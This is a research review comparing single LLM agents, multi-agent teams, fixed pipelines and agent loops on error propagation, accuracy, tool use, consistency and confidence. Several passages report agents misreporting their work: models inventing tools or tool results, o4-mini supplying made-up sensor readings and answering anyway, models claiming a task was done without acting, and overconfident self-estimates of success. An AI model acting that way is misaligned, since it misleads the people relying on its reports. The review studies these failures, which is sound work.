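Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent, and the test can't distinguish them from correct ones. The test therefore gives a minimum for shared errors, which can be close to zero for models that rarely contradict themselves.

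### What happens to a claim as agents pass it on

Many agents in a team use each other's work as input without reviewing it, so an error in one agent's message can become another agent's starting point. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this by passing claims through five agents in a row, all running the same model, and repeated the experiment with five different models. The share of outputs that still had the original meaning fell from 74.7% after the first agent to 62.7% after the fifth. The share that had drifted from the claim or lost it rose from 2.3% to 7.4%, and unsupported details also became more common.

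Errors accumulated, but most of the change happened at the first step. After that, the loss was only about 4% per agent. If every agent had altered claims as often as the first one did, only about 23% of claims would have survived all five.

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent commonly formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and then one of them acted on it. The median number of steps before a visible failure was 5 for fabricated facts and 8.5 for misread results. In one system, 20% of the failures began when the managing agent gave the group the wrong task. A reviewer who compared the group's answer only with that task would have missed the mistake.

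*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies three conditions that help such errors spread: agents exchange free-form text instead of structured data, they all run the same model, and they lose track of the overall goal, so nobody checks the work against it.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of team failure in a widely used classification. According to a summary by Kim and colleagues, these fall into three groups: flaws in the specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. The managing agent's wrong task belongs to the first group, an agent's misunderstanding of another agent's message to the second, and a reviewer's approval of unsupported work to the third. Adding a reviewer directly addresses only the third group, and it creates more messages that agents can misunderstand.

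### When agents revise after reading each other

In a debate, agents answer separately, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. This can spread a good argument or a bad one. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) illustrates the risk with a made-up exchange about aspirin. One agent recommends daily use on incomplete evidence, a second checks the claim only superficially, and the unsupported advice reaches the user.

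The experiment used two small, older models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, on multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then was given the other's reasoning and answered again. The table shows how many answers changed.

| Subject | Model revising | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Phi-3 | 60.3% | 20 | 1 | 93.1% |
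| Cybersecurity | Gemma-2 | 87.9% | 5 | 2 | 93.1% |
| Machine learning | Phi-3 | 94.5% | 6 | 2 | 98.2% |
| Machine learning | Gemma-2 | 95.5% | 4 | 2 | 97.3% |
| Networking | Phi-3 | 83.7% | 11 | 3 | 91.8% |
| Networking | Gemma-2 | 90.8% | 5 | 6 | 89.8% |

Phi-3's large gain in cybersecurity came mostly from catching up with Gemma-2, which already scored 87.9% alone. In the last row, Gemma-2 lost accuracy in networking even though it fixed five of its nine wrong answers and changed only about 7% of its right answers to wrong ones. The same tradeoff occurs when a model reviews its own answer.

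A third model, Llama 3.2, then acted as a judge, reading the original reasoning and both revised answers. It reached 94.8% in cybersecurity but only 88.8% in networking, worse than Gemma-2 alone. Sakib and Das tested models exchanging reasoning on quiz questions, with only about 60 to 110 questions per subject. Despite the paper's title, they did not test a monitor that interrupts agents during a run.

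### One agent compared with a team

The most detailed comparison of agents and teams on longer tasks is the December 2025 study by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, a different group from the one that measured shared errors. They tested five arrangements:

- A single agent does everything.
- Three independent agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
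- A central agent divides the work among three others, checks the results and combines them.
- Three agents debate over three rounds.
- A hybrid adds direct messages between agents to the central arrangement.

The study tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table compares the independent and central teams with a single agent. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

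| Task | Single agent's success | Independent team | Central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Debate did better than either on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all team arrangements and benchmarks was −0.3%.

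The difference between finance and planning comes largely from whether the work can be divided. For a question about a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. In the planning task, a single agent can make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A central team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third was doing necessary work. The agents spent effort on messages that they could have spent on the task.

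All the arrangements had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also describe their computing budgets as equal, but their other figures make this doubtful. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while the three workers in a central team could take up to 45 in total. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per token as the central team, at almost the same average success rate, which suggests that the team used more tokens. If the teams did use more computation, their losses are stronger evidence against them, but part of their gain in finance may have come from the extra computation.

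### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a stronger agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the burden of coordination remains. The table is also consistent with the estimate, since both kinds of team did worse than the single agent on all three tasks above the threshold.

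The exact threshold is less certain. It comes from dividing two regression coefficients, one of which is not significantly different from zero. The other measures how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's success rate. It was significant in the basic analysis, but not after the researchers accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). Some results also don't fit the threshold. Debate helped on office tasks, even though the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and the central team did worse on command-line tasks, even though the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. Whether the work can be divided is probably a better guide than the threshold alone.

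### What "error amplification" measures

The study reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 with a central agent. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks as a single agent, because a single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks on average.

The figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record, with a single agent set to 1. Kim and colleagues also define a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so the ratio is 63.0/53.4, or about 1.2. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure.

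The third measure was factual errors. Independent teams made only 4.6% more than a single agent, because joining separate outputs neither corrects an agent's errors nor passes them to other agents to build on. Teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer on average, and up to 31.4% fewer in finance, where the answers were structured numbers. This is the study's best evidence that agents can catch one another's mistakes. But the central team's results show that fewer factual errors did not always mean more completed tasks.

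A single agent left out information it had already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%. Central checking reduced this to 8.3%. The hybrid's additional channels for correction also gave agents more ways to misunderstand one another, and it had the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the central team.

### Can the best arrangement be predicted?

Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict success from the language model's ability, the task and measures of coordination. On configurations not used to fit it, the statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A version that used only the language model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents had an R² of 0.360, so the coordination measures added little. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

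The statistical model was better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of the held-out cases. It did worse with newer language models, wrongly predicting that the hybrid would be best on web research for each of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

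The two weaker agents gained much more from a team than GPT-5.2 did, which fits the idea that strong agents leave fewer errors for teammates to fix. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results exaggerates all three gains, and GPT-5.2's three-point gain could easily be due to chance.

Mixing strong and weak models did not solve the problem either. On the same benchmark, central teams of mixed models scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model, while mixed debate teams scored 2 points higher. All these models are several releases old, and stronger models may coordinate better. The much larger teams that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 are not a counterexample, because a proof checker, not another agent, determined which results were accepted.

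## The same model with and without the agent loop

The most direct way to measure what the agent loop adds is to give one model the same tasks in a single pass, in a fixed pipeline and as an agent. Few experiments include all three. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) does, using questions about biology papers, and so does *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026), using questions about program code. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) compares single-pass generation with agents on patient records, and *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compares pipelines with agents on software problems.

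| Task | Model | Single pass | Fixed pipeline | Agent | Cost of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about biology papers | Qwen3.8-27B | 38.7% | 21.1% | 87.4% | About 7 tool calls per question |
| Diagnoses from a patient's record | GPT 5.3 | 0.71 | – | 0.84 | Up to 40 actions |
| Summary of a patient's record | GPT 5.3 | 0.34 | – | 0.14 | Up to 40 actions |
| Software problems | GPT-4 | – | 2.7% | 18.0% | $2.51 each (pipeline $0.13) |
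| Software problems | GPT-4o | – | 32.0% | 18.3% | $2.53 each (pipeline $0.70) |
| Questions about program code | Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 8 times the pipeline's tokens |

The medical scores run from 0 to 1. All the scores measure final results, so they would not reflect the weaker reasoning that a model with a code interpreter can use to reach a right answer.

The loop helped a great deal in some cases and did real harm in others. Its effect depends largely on whether the task needs information the model lacks, whether anything can check the results, and whether the model uses its tools competently.

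### Looking up what the model does not know

Fischer and colleagues built Munin, an agent that answers questions from a research group's collection of papers. They tested it on 199 questions from LitQA2, a set of biology questions that each depend on a particular paper. In the single pass, Qwen3.8-27B answered from memory. The pipeline pasted the five documents in the collection closest to the question into the prompt. The agent could search the collection and the web, read whole papers, and search again if it had not found the answer.

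The agent raised the model's accuracy from 38.7% to 87.4%. When the agent gave an answer, it was wrong 5% of the time, compared with 60% for the model alone. The gain is much larger than those in HalluHard, perhaps because each question here has one short answer in one known paper.

The pipeline did worse than the model alone. It pasted in only abstracts, and when these lacked the answer, Qwen often responded that the information was unavailable. Qwen declined to answer half of the questions, including some that it could have answered from memory.

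This makes the pipeline a weak baseline. The agent could read full papers and web pages as well as choose its own searches, so its lead doesn't show how much choosing searches contributed. Without web access, the agent still scored 66.3%, keeping 28 points of the 49-point gain. A pipeline that supplied passages from the full papers would be a fairer test. Fischer and colleagues also designed the system they tested.

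Another experiment by Fischer and colleagues gives better evidence of where the agent's answers came from. Without web access, the agent got 54% of 50 questions right when the source papers were in the collection and 4% when they were removed. It usually declined to answer rather than guess.

A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gained much less from the same papers. It scored 40.7% from memory, about the same as Qwen, but only 56.3% as an agent. The loop mainly reduced its wrong answers, from 87 to 13, while its right answers rose from 81 to 112.

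### When the prompt already contains the evidence

In Munin's case, the agent had information that the model alone lacked. Park and colleagues designed an experiment that separates this advantage from the effect of the loop. They built a simulated hospital record system with synthetic patients and tested three models on 100 of them in three setups. In the first, the model read the relevant chart and answered in a single pass. In the second, it ran as an agent that started with the same chart. In the third, the agent started with only the patient's number and had to fetch everything through the system's 13 tools.

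The difference between the fetching agent and the single pass then splits into two parts:

S(fetch) − S(single) = [S(chart) − S(single)] + [S(fetch) − S(chart)]

S is the score of each version. The loop accounts for the first bracket, because both versions start with the same chart, and fetching accounts for the second. GPT 5.3 had these results, with small differences due to rounding:

| Task | Single pass with chart | Agent with chart | Agent that fetches | Effect of the loop | Effect of fetching |
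|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the patient's diagnoses | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 | −0.043 | +0.180 |
| Summarise the chart | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 | −0.146 | −0.054 |
| Find the relevant sections | 0.826 | 0.668 | 0.674 | −0.158 | +0.006 |
| Infer why a doctor ordered a scan | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.521 | −0.014 | +0.016 |

Outside diagnosis, the loop lowered the score for all three models on all three tasks. Some of this loss came from unfinished runs, because a run scored zero if it produced no readable answer within 40 actions. Failed runs used an average of 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones. Park and colleagues tested only one scaffold, and a better one might lower scores less.

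Diagnosis was the exception, because all three models did better as fetching agents than in a single pass, by 0.14 to 0.34. Park and colleagues attribute this to the need to assemble evidence from many visits. But the single-pass model already had the relevant chart, so the agent must have gained from how it received the evidence rather than from having more of it.

Llama 4 Scout's result is a reason for caution. It came ninth of ten models in the main single-pass test of diagnosis, but as a fetching agent it scored 0.894, above GPT 5.3 and Mistral Large. That is about the same as the best of seven physicians, who worked on a smaller set of patients. Such a large jump by a weak model suggests that the record system may have presented diagnoses in a more convenient form than the chart did, which the experiment can't rule out.

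Whether fetching helps may also depend on how well a model handles long prompts. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave agents broken networks to repair. The configuration files had up to 200,000 lines, and the faults were in less than 1% of them on average. GPT-5 mini scored 49.1% on repair when the prompt contained everything and 40.8% when the model had to fetch what it needed. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did better when it fetched, scoring 20.0% compared with 14.8%.

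Looking up information can make an agent less accurate, even if it looks in the right place. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered questions using reports from a program that simulates water chemistry. GPT-5.2 was 9.4 points less accurate when it had to look up parts of a report than when the scaffold put the report in its context. The loss was the same for reports short enough to fit in the context. The researchers read 30 of the failures by hand, and only one involved the wrong section of a report.

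If a developer already knows which documents a question needs and can fit them in the prompt, they should therefore not expect a strong model to do better by fetching the documents itself.

### Deciding from a summary

A long run can produce more text than fits in the context, so many scaffolds replace old material with a summary, which can lose information. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured this effect in an investment workflow where one model summarises a document and another makes a decision from the summary.

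The study used 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls from large American companies. GPT-5.4 mini reduced each document to a list of points about 4% of its original length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then classified the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full document and once from the summary.

Models sometimes change their decision when they read the same document again, so Lee and colleagues also measured how often this happens. The table gives the share of decisions that differed from the original, averaged over the two deciding models.

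| What the deciding model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to preserve caveats | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| An agent's choice between two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The ordinary summaries changed more than four times as many decisions as rereading did. They tended to keep the main results and drop the qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back restored the original decision in 37% of the cases where it had changed, while adding the same number of other facts restored it in 16% to 19%.

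Most of the improvement on filings came from a better prompt. In the last row, two models each wrote a summary, and an agent checked their disagreements against the source before choosing one of the summaries. The chosen summary was significantly better than an ordinary summary, but not significantly better than a single summary written with the improved prompt.

Nobody knows which decision was right, so a changed decision is not necessarily wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. The system's forecasts matched later returns about 13% less well with ordinary summaries than with full documents, but 8% better with the agent's choices. Dropping detail can improve forecasts if the detail was mostly noise.

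### When software can check the work

SWE-bench gives a system a project's code and a problem report from GitHub, then runs tests on the patch the system returns. Xia and colleagues compared results on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 of these problems.

The earliest systems searched for files that shared words with the bug report, then had the model write a patch in one attempt. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems this way. With SWE-agent, which let it open files, edit them and run commands, GPT-4 solved 18.0% at about 19 times the cost. An agent can keep looking if its first search misses the right file, whereas a system that gets only one attempt will fail.

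Xia and colleagues then showed that much of this gain didn't require an agent. Their pipeline, Agentless, always follows the same steps:

1. The model picks likely files from a list of names, and a similarity search adds others.
2. The model narrows these down to particular functions and then to the places to edit.
3. The model writes 40 candidate patches.
4. The software keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then tries them on a new test that the model has written to reproduce the problem.
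5. The software submits the most common of the remaining patches.

With GPT-4o, the Agentless pipeline solved 32.0% of the problems for $0.70 each, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% for $2.53 each. Agentless had the advantage of choosing among 40 patches, so the comparison partly measures the value of repeated sampling, but Agentless was cheaper even with the extra samples.

Other agents did better. AutoCodeRover-v2, also with GPT-4o, solved 92 problems to Agentless's 96, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MentatBot, a commercial agent that used GPT-4o, solved 114. These results suggest that in 2024 a good pipeline could match most agents, but not all.

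Agentless also ran tests, so a system does not need an agent loop to benefit from outside feedback. But the tests the model wrote were poor. Of the 213 that reproduced the reported problem, only 94 accepted the developers' correct patch. To compensate, the pipeline checked the existing tests first and ignored the new test if every patch failed it.

Scores have risen a lot since then. SWE-agent had reached 56.7% on the same problems by mid-2025, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). *XAgent* (2026) reports 62% for an agent that runs the program to find the fault. Models and scaffolds both improved, so the rise doesn't show how much the loop contributes.

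The network experiment is a more controlled comparison. Asadli and colleagues ran four models on 231 broken networks, first in a single pass and then as agents that could fetch files and make repeated edits. On average, the agents' repair scores were 12 points higher, and the share of network requirements they newly broke was 17 points lower. The agents received no feedback on whether their repairs worked.

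Two of the models then gained access to a verifier, which simulates the network and reports which requirements it meets. This made both models safer but only one of them better at repairs:

| Model | Repair score without verifier | Repair score with verifier | Newly broken without verifier | Newly broken with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2% | 40.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.6% | 20.0% | 5.6% | 2.9% |

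Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made GPT-5 mini more conservative in its edits. Both versions had the same 30-step limit, so each call to the verifier also left one fewer step for repairs. For a live network, the safer version may still be preferable.

### A form that did better than an agent

Narasimhan's study is the clearest case of an agent losing to both alternatives. The task was to turn a question in English into a query for Joern, a tool that analyses source code. Joern can find, for example, every path by which a user's input reaches a database, but its query language is obscure, and models see little of it in training. Narasimhan wrote 20 questions about two Java projects, and each model attempted every question three times in each of three designs:

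- In the direct design, the model wrote the query itself, with documentation and examples in its prompt.
- In the form design, the model filled in fixed fields, such as the type of query and the start and end of a data path. An ordinary program then turned the form into a query.
- In the agent design, the model could call five tools, such as one that finds methods and one that traces data, for up to ten steps. It then wrote an answer.

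If a query caused an error in the direct design, the model received the error message and could try again, up to three attempts in total, so this design was not strictly single-pass. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

| Model | Direct | Form | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |

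The table has no agent score for Llama 3.3 70B because technical faults ended 36 of its 60 runs.

The agents failed in three recurring ways. Sometimes a tool returned a large, only partly relevant result, and the agent reasoned wrongly from it. Sometimes the agent kept gathering context without getting closer to an answer, and Qwen 2.5 72B reached the ten-step limit in 8 of its 60 runs. In other runs, the agent got the right result from a tool but misread or garbled it in the final answer.

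Qwen 2.5 72B took an average of 4.8 steps per run. If every step had to be right, a 25% success rate would correspond to about 75% accuracy per step. Narasimhan thinks errors compounded this way, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

The agents' answers were also harder to score, because they were ordinary text rather than Joern's own output. A more lenient comparison raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score from 25% to 35%, still below the direct design's score. The agents never solved a question that the form design had missed.

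As in the cosmology calculations, few of the mistakes produced error messages. In the direct design, 98% of Qwen 2.5 72B's queries ran without an error, but only 43% gave the right result. The form prevented many of these errors because the model only had to choose the right fields and names. Even so, between 35% and 47% of smaller models' attempts failed, mostly because the form was invalid.

However, the form's success depended on Narasimhan designing it, and the program behind it, to cover all 20 questions. A new kind of question would need new fields, whereas an agent could at least attempt it. An agent with the form as one of its tools might have combined the advantages of both, but the study didn't include one. All four models date from 2024, and two are small. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in every design, so the ranking may no longer hold.

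### Competence with tools

Skipping a tool was the most common failure in *ToolFailBench*. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, measured how such failures vary with model size, using 1,980 invoice-processing tasks, half of which included images. The system had to read an invoice, look up the matching record in a database and update it. Their error counts give these rates for seven of the models:

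| Model | Succeeded | Failed to start a tool | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.9% | 83.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 41.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.6% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Functionary 70B | 53.2% | 45.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest model failed to start the database update in 89% of the tasks with images, while the 32-billion-parameter model never failed to start a tool. But larger models did not always do better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen did slightly worse than the 32-billion one, and Functionary 70B, which was built for calling tools, did far worse than a Qwen model a fifth of its size.

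Huang, Malwe and Wang reviewed 200 failures by the weaker models. In about 68%, the model replied in text without calling a tool, for instance by stating the invoice number and amount as if that completed the task. In the rest, it tried to call a tool but got the name or format wrong.

Some training that makes models better at using tools also makes them more likely to invent tools or their results. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, gave models questions that only a particular tool could answer, such as the current time in a town, but provided no tools. The correct response was to say that the tool was unavailable. Qwen2.5-7B made up a tool or its result 34.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning in which the model reasoned before acting raised that rate to 90.2%, while the same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%.

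The trained model also improved at real tool calls, and its score on a separate test rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. Training on maths problems, which involved no tools, increased the invented calls too. But the version trained to reason also learned its training task better than the version trained without reasoning, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

The effect was much smaller in newer models. When Yin and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the rate of invented tools rose from 5.1% to 8.8%. A scaffold can reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but it can't easily detect a made-up result in the model's final answer.

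When a tool rejects a bad call, the model may not make a better one. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) describes a factory task in which o4-mini called a summary tool that takes no inputs. In seven of eight calls, the model supplied invented sensor readings. The tool rejected those calls, but the model gave an answer anyway.

Single-step tests can miss differences in how often models complete full runs. In *System1-Arena* (2026), three models each chose the right action 67.8% of the time when tested one step at a time, but they completed 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of full runs.

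Reliability depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models from 2023 to 2026 on office tasks. The original test extracted tool calls from the model's ordinary text, and badly formatted calls were the main cause of failure in 2024. Switching to the structured format that model providers now offer eliminated these failures, even for the older models.

*AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) tested six models in 18 scaffolds. On requests for time off, o3-mini succeeded in 15.5% of attempts on average, but in 56.7% with its best scaffold. On a harder customer-service task, Claude Sonnet 4 invented tools, inputs or agents in 36% of attempts when several agents wrote out their reasoning before each action, but never in the other scaffolds.

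A scaffold that works well with one model can also work poorly with another. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AstaBench, in which GPT-5 did slightly better than the older o3 in a general-purpose scaffold. But three specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with the models their developers had built them around. An experiment with one scaffold, like those of Park and Narasimhan, can therefore underestimate what a model could do as an agent.

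## Repeated runs, stated confidence and the damage a failure does

Most of the comparisons so far give each system one average score. Someone who hands a task to an agent also needs to know whether this attempt will succeed, whether to believe the agent when it reports success, and how much harm a failure could do. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these separately.

The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the 165 research questions in the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it. The researchers then reworded each instruction five ways, introduced tool faults such as timeouts at a rate of 20%, and changed date formats and field names. After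 each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

### A score for consistency

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

A success-or-failure outcome with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which can't exceed 1/4. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The study averages this value over all tasks.

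| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each and succeeds five times on one, four times on another and never on the last. Its accuracy is 60%, and its consistency is (1 + 0.36 + 1)/3, or 0.79. An agent that succeeds three times out of five on each task is also 60% accurate, but its consistency is 0.04.

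An agent that fails every task also scores a perfect 1, so the number is useful only alongside accuracy. Using only five runs can also overstate an agent's consistency. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, its true consistency would be 0, but its measured score would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes all have the same outcome by chance.

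### Calibration is not enough

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. The study measures it as the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, so guessing would score 50%.

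An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Another agent might also be right 70% of the time but report 95% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. It is badly overconfident, yet a user who rejected every answer below 90% would keep all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

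### What improved in two years

Over the 24 months of model releases that the study covers, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The parts moved at different speeds:

| Property | Recent models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Clearly better, especially in Claude models |
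| Breaking rules during a task | Less frequent |
| Coping with tool faults and changed formats | Near the maximum in most models |
| Coping with a reworded instruction | Modestly better, with wide differences between models |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Little change |

The improvements started from a low base. On τ-bench, every agent was still overconfident, and most models' stated confidence did not indicate which attempts had succeeded.

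Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a public summary of the project, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Constant failure could also explain some of it, since a weak model that never solves the hard tasks gets a perfect consistency score on them.

The same property of the formula weakens the main comparison between accuracy and reliability. If a new model solves a task half the time and its predecessor never solved it, accuracy on that task rises by 50 points and consistency falls from 1 to 0. Most users would still prefer the new model. Some of reliability's lag behind accuracy may therefore be a normal stage of improvement, in which models solve a task occasionally before they solve it dependably.

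The study tested only agents, with one scaffold per benchmark, so it has nothing to compare the agent loop with and does not show that agents are less reliable than single-pass generation.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement because current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would make this measurement redundant. Under the formula, an agent with average accuracy a can't have a consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that almost always completes its tasks must therefore be consistent, but its accuracy doesn't indicate how bad its remaining failures are.

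### Why runs of the same task diverge

Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 tasks that use everyday and professional software, with about 20 rounds of tool calls per task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed the records of 22 models that attempted each task three times. Across 2,286 model-task pairs, the model failed all three times in 65.0%, succeeded all three times in 12.5% and had mixed results in 22.5%. When a model solved a task at least once, it succeeded all three times in only 36% of cases. The Princeton formula would give these records a consistency of about 0.80, but four-fifths of that score comes from tasks the model always failed.

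Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models, and measured how closely each run matched the list:

overlap = (tools in both the run and the list) / (tools in either)

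If a run uses five tools and four of them are on a list of six, the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57, because four of the seven distinct tools appear in both. Overlap averaged 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed ones, which corresponds to a difference of about 5 percentage points in the chance of success.

The difference was indistinguishable from zero at the halfway point, 0.015 three-quarters of the way through, and 0.039 at the end. After a call to a tool that was not on the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. Lee concludes that runs drift off course gradually, as small random deviations reinforce one another, and that a single early mistake does not decide the outcome.

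This late drift may be compatible with the studies of failed runs, which placed the decisive mistake early, because Lee's measure counts only the names of tools. It would have missed the mistake of the agent that built a website in the wrong folder, since that agent was using suitable tools. An agent working from a false assumption may start trying unusual tools only after it runs into trouble, in which case the late drift is a symptom of the failure. Lee acknowledges that the records can't rule out a hidden factor that causes both the drift and the failure, and proposes an experiment in which the scaffold steers some runs back toward the usual tools.

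Lee also estimates that, among tasks with mixed results, a monitor that restarted the third of runs with the lowest overlap at the three-quarter mark would raise those runs' success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this, and the estimate assumes that a restarted run will match the list as well as successful runs do. Judging by Lee's counts, an ordinary attempt at these tasks succeeds about 49% of the time, so restarting alone might bring only about half of the gain.

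### Confidence in finished work

An agent that could tell when it had failed could retry or ask for help. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can do this on 100 programming problems from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. After a model wrote a patch, a second agent running the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that the patch worked.

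| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | Discrimination (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The reviewing agents could read the code but couldn't execute it or run tests, so they were much like a model rereading its own answer. The estimates were too high and barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. A developer who accepted every patch with a high estimate would have accepted mostly broken ones.

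Estimates made before work began were slightly better at identifying successes (62%, 53% and 64%), though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent that had read only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. The reviewer estimated 82% after reading a patch that looked reasonable but turned out to fail.

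Confidence estimates made during a run were no better at warning of failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell slightly more in runs that went on to succeed. A scaffold that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would have stopped many of these successful runs.

Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs reduced, from 72% to 45%, the share of failing patches that received an estimate of 70% or more. In one example, the reviewer with the ordinary prompt gave 85% to a one-line change that added a field to a library catalogue's search. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it had correctly identified that a later function would drop the field from the output.

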